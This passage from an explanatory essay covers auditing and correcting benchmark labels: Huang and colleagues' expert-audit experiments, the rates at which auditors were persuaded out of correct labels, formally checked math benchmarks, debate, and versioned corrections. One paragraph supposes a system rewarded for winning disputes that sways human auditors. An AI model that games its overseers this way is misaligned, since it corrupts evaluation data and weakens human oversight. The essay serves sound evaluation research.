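Huang and colleagues tested the protocol with PhD students who had published in the fields they were checking. The claims included 143 hidden test items whose answers the researchers already knew. In 120 of these, the researchers had planted an error, for example by swapping the findings of two studies. Working alone, the students got 60.8% of the hidden items right. They then audited three increasingly strong agents, one per round, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, about 86% and 90.9%.

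Someone who marked every hidden item as unsupported would have scored 84%, so the 60.8% mainly shows how often experts missed planted errors. It doesn't mean that 39% of their labels on ordinary claims were wrong. The study also had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without an agent's help, so some of the gain could have come from the extra time. Extra time seems unlikely to explain much of the gain, because in the first audit round the experts corrected none of the 16 mistakes that the agent shared.

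Those 16 shared mistakes reveal a weakness of the protocol. If the challenger agrees with a wrong label, the label stays in place until a different system disputes it. The protocol can also favour the systems that take part. DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in the last two rounds and then scored 83.4% on the resulting benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. Its lead is probably real, because no rival beat it on the hidden items, whose answers didn't depend on any challenger. But the labels it helped to write may have made that lead larger.

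The later rounds took less expert time than the first. The original labels took 65.5% of the expert time spent on the 621 claims in the test set, and the last round, when 182 claims still needed an expert, took only 5.7%. A team with less money could audit a random share of the disputes. When Huang and colleagues recalculated the results as if experts had audited only half the disputes in each round, accuracy still reached 85.3%.

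### Could a persuasive system talk auditors out of correct labels?

An auditor who reads a fluent argument for the wrong answer may accept it, just as online workers in an earlier experiment shifted towards a model's suggested labels. Huang and colleagues recorded how often this happened, and their percentages match the first audit round. Converted into counts, the percentages show that the expert was right and the agent wrong on 23 of the 143 hidden items. The experts kept the correct answer on 19 and gave it up on four, or about 17%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 39%.

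The agent corrected many more mistakes than it caused. Experts switched to the correct answer on 32 of the 40 items where they were initially wrong and the agent was right.

That favourable balance depended on how poor the original labels were. Suppose 95% of 1,000 labels are right, and a challenger is right on 80% of the items, with errors unrelated to those in the labels. It would dispute 190 correct labels and 40 wrong ones. If auditors accepted its challenges at the same rates as these experts did, they would correct 32 labels and introduce 33 new errors. A protocol that greatly improves a weak reference standard could fail to improve a good one.

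The experiment also didn't test a system that tries to win disputes. These figures come from the weakest of the three agents, which was trying to check facts. The experts knew that both they and the agents could be wrong, and their full pay depended on the hidden items. Auditors who are less alert, or who face a system that developers have rewarded for getting its challenges accepted, may do worse.

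A team can measure how often its auditors overturn correct labels by including some well-written challenges to labels it knows are right. It can also hide which of the two rationales belongs to the current label and require quotations that the auditor can look up. Requiring a second approval does not always help. Huang and colleagues changed a label only if a human and an AI auditor both agreed, which blocked some good changes as well as bad ones. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in the second round but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

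### When systems know more than the available experts

Sometimes no available expert can reliably judge an answer. In mathematics, a computer can check the answer instead if it is a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Nobody could write an answer key, but a program can check whether a submitted proof is valid. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems within the benchmark's budget, and four other models solved none.

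People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. AI wrote 18 of the 68 formal statements, and Epoch AI was still seeking expert review of them when it released the benchmark. A failed attempt is also ambiguous, because a model may find a proof but be unable to translate it into Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mainly because the standard library lacked a result the proof relied on.

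Proofs in ordinary language still need human judgement. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs by AI systems. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, and some proofs were borderline.

Later outcomes can also settle questions that experts couldn't answer at the time, but they are often missing for cases nobody acted on. If doctors operate only on patients with suspicious scans, surgery won't reveal the tumours that the scans missed.

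New evidence may also concern a slightly different claim from the one that was labeled. One SciFact claim is that ADHD medication doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The dataset marks it as supported, in line with a 2011 study. A 2024 study with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, a broader category that includes high blood pressure. This finding may justify a new note on the label, but it doesn't clearly show that the old verdict was wrong.

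The remaining option is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than either of them. Each system is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge only has to assess specific points. Audit-then-score is a limited version of debate because the rationale for the current label can't be extended to answer the challenge.

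In their audit of SciFact, Huang and colleagues tried something close to a one-round debate. For 17 disputed claims, experts compared the dataset's case with the agent's without knowing which was which. They sided with the dataset on six claims and the agent on four, but couldn't reach a confident decision on the other seven, so any such procedure needs an "unresolved" verdict.

### Rules for a correction

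A correction should keep the old label and its reasons in the verdict's record and add the new label beside them, with the date, the name or code of whoever approved it, and an explanation. For an airline run, the entry might read, "Stated the price before charging: changed from no to yes. The packet had cut off the end of tool call 9, which contains the quote." If the label changed because the rubric did, the entry should give the new rubric version.

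The reason for a correction can also show where to look for other errors. If software cut off the end of a tool result in one packet, it may have done the same in others, so the team should search for those before publishing anything. The people approving corrections should not know how each change would affect the rankings, and they should finish before anyone recalculates the scores.

The team then issues a new version of the whole set, with a list of changes, and keeps the old version available, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Releasing corrections in batches avoids a new version every week. Items that nobody can settle need an "uncertain" label, as in *HLE-Verified*, and the team can report scores with and without these items.

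The team has to recalculate earlier scores for every system in the comparison, including those that didn't prompt the correction. For the two LLM judges above, it can reuse their saved verdicts and publish both results, 84 to 81 in favor of A on version 1 and 84 to 81 in favor of B on version 2. A three-point gap on 100 runs is too small to show which judge is better in either version, so the team shouldn't announce B as the new winner.

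If a correction changes the question, saved answers are of little use, and the systems have to run again on the new wording. Epoch AI did this for a selection of notable models, according to Backlist. If an older model is no longer available, its score should stay with version 1 and be left out of the new ranking.

Finally, someone has to find out where the old labels were used. If an engineer used them to tune a judge's prompt, the prompt may contain a rule that exists only to reproduce a labeling mistake. The team should retest that judge and reconsider any decision that depended on its verdicts, such as the release of an agent that only just passed.
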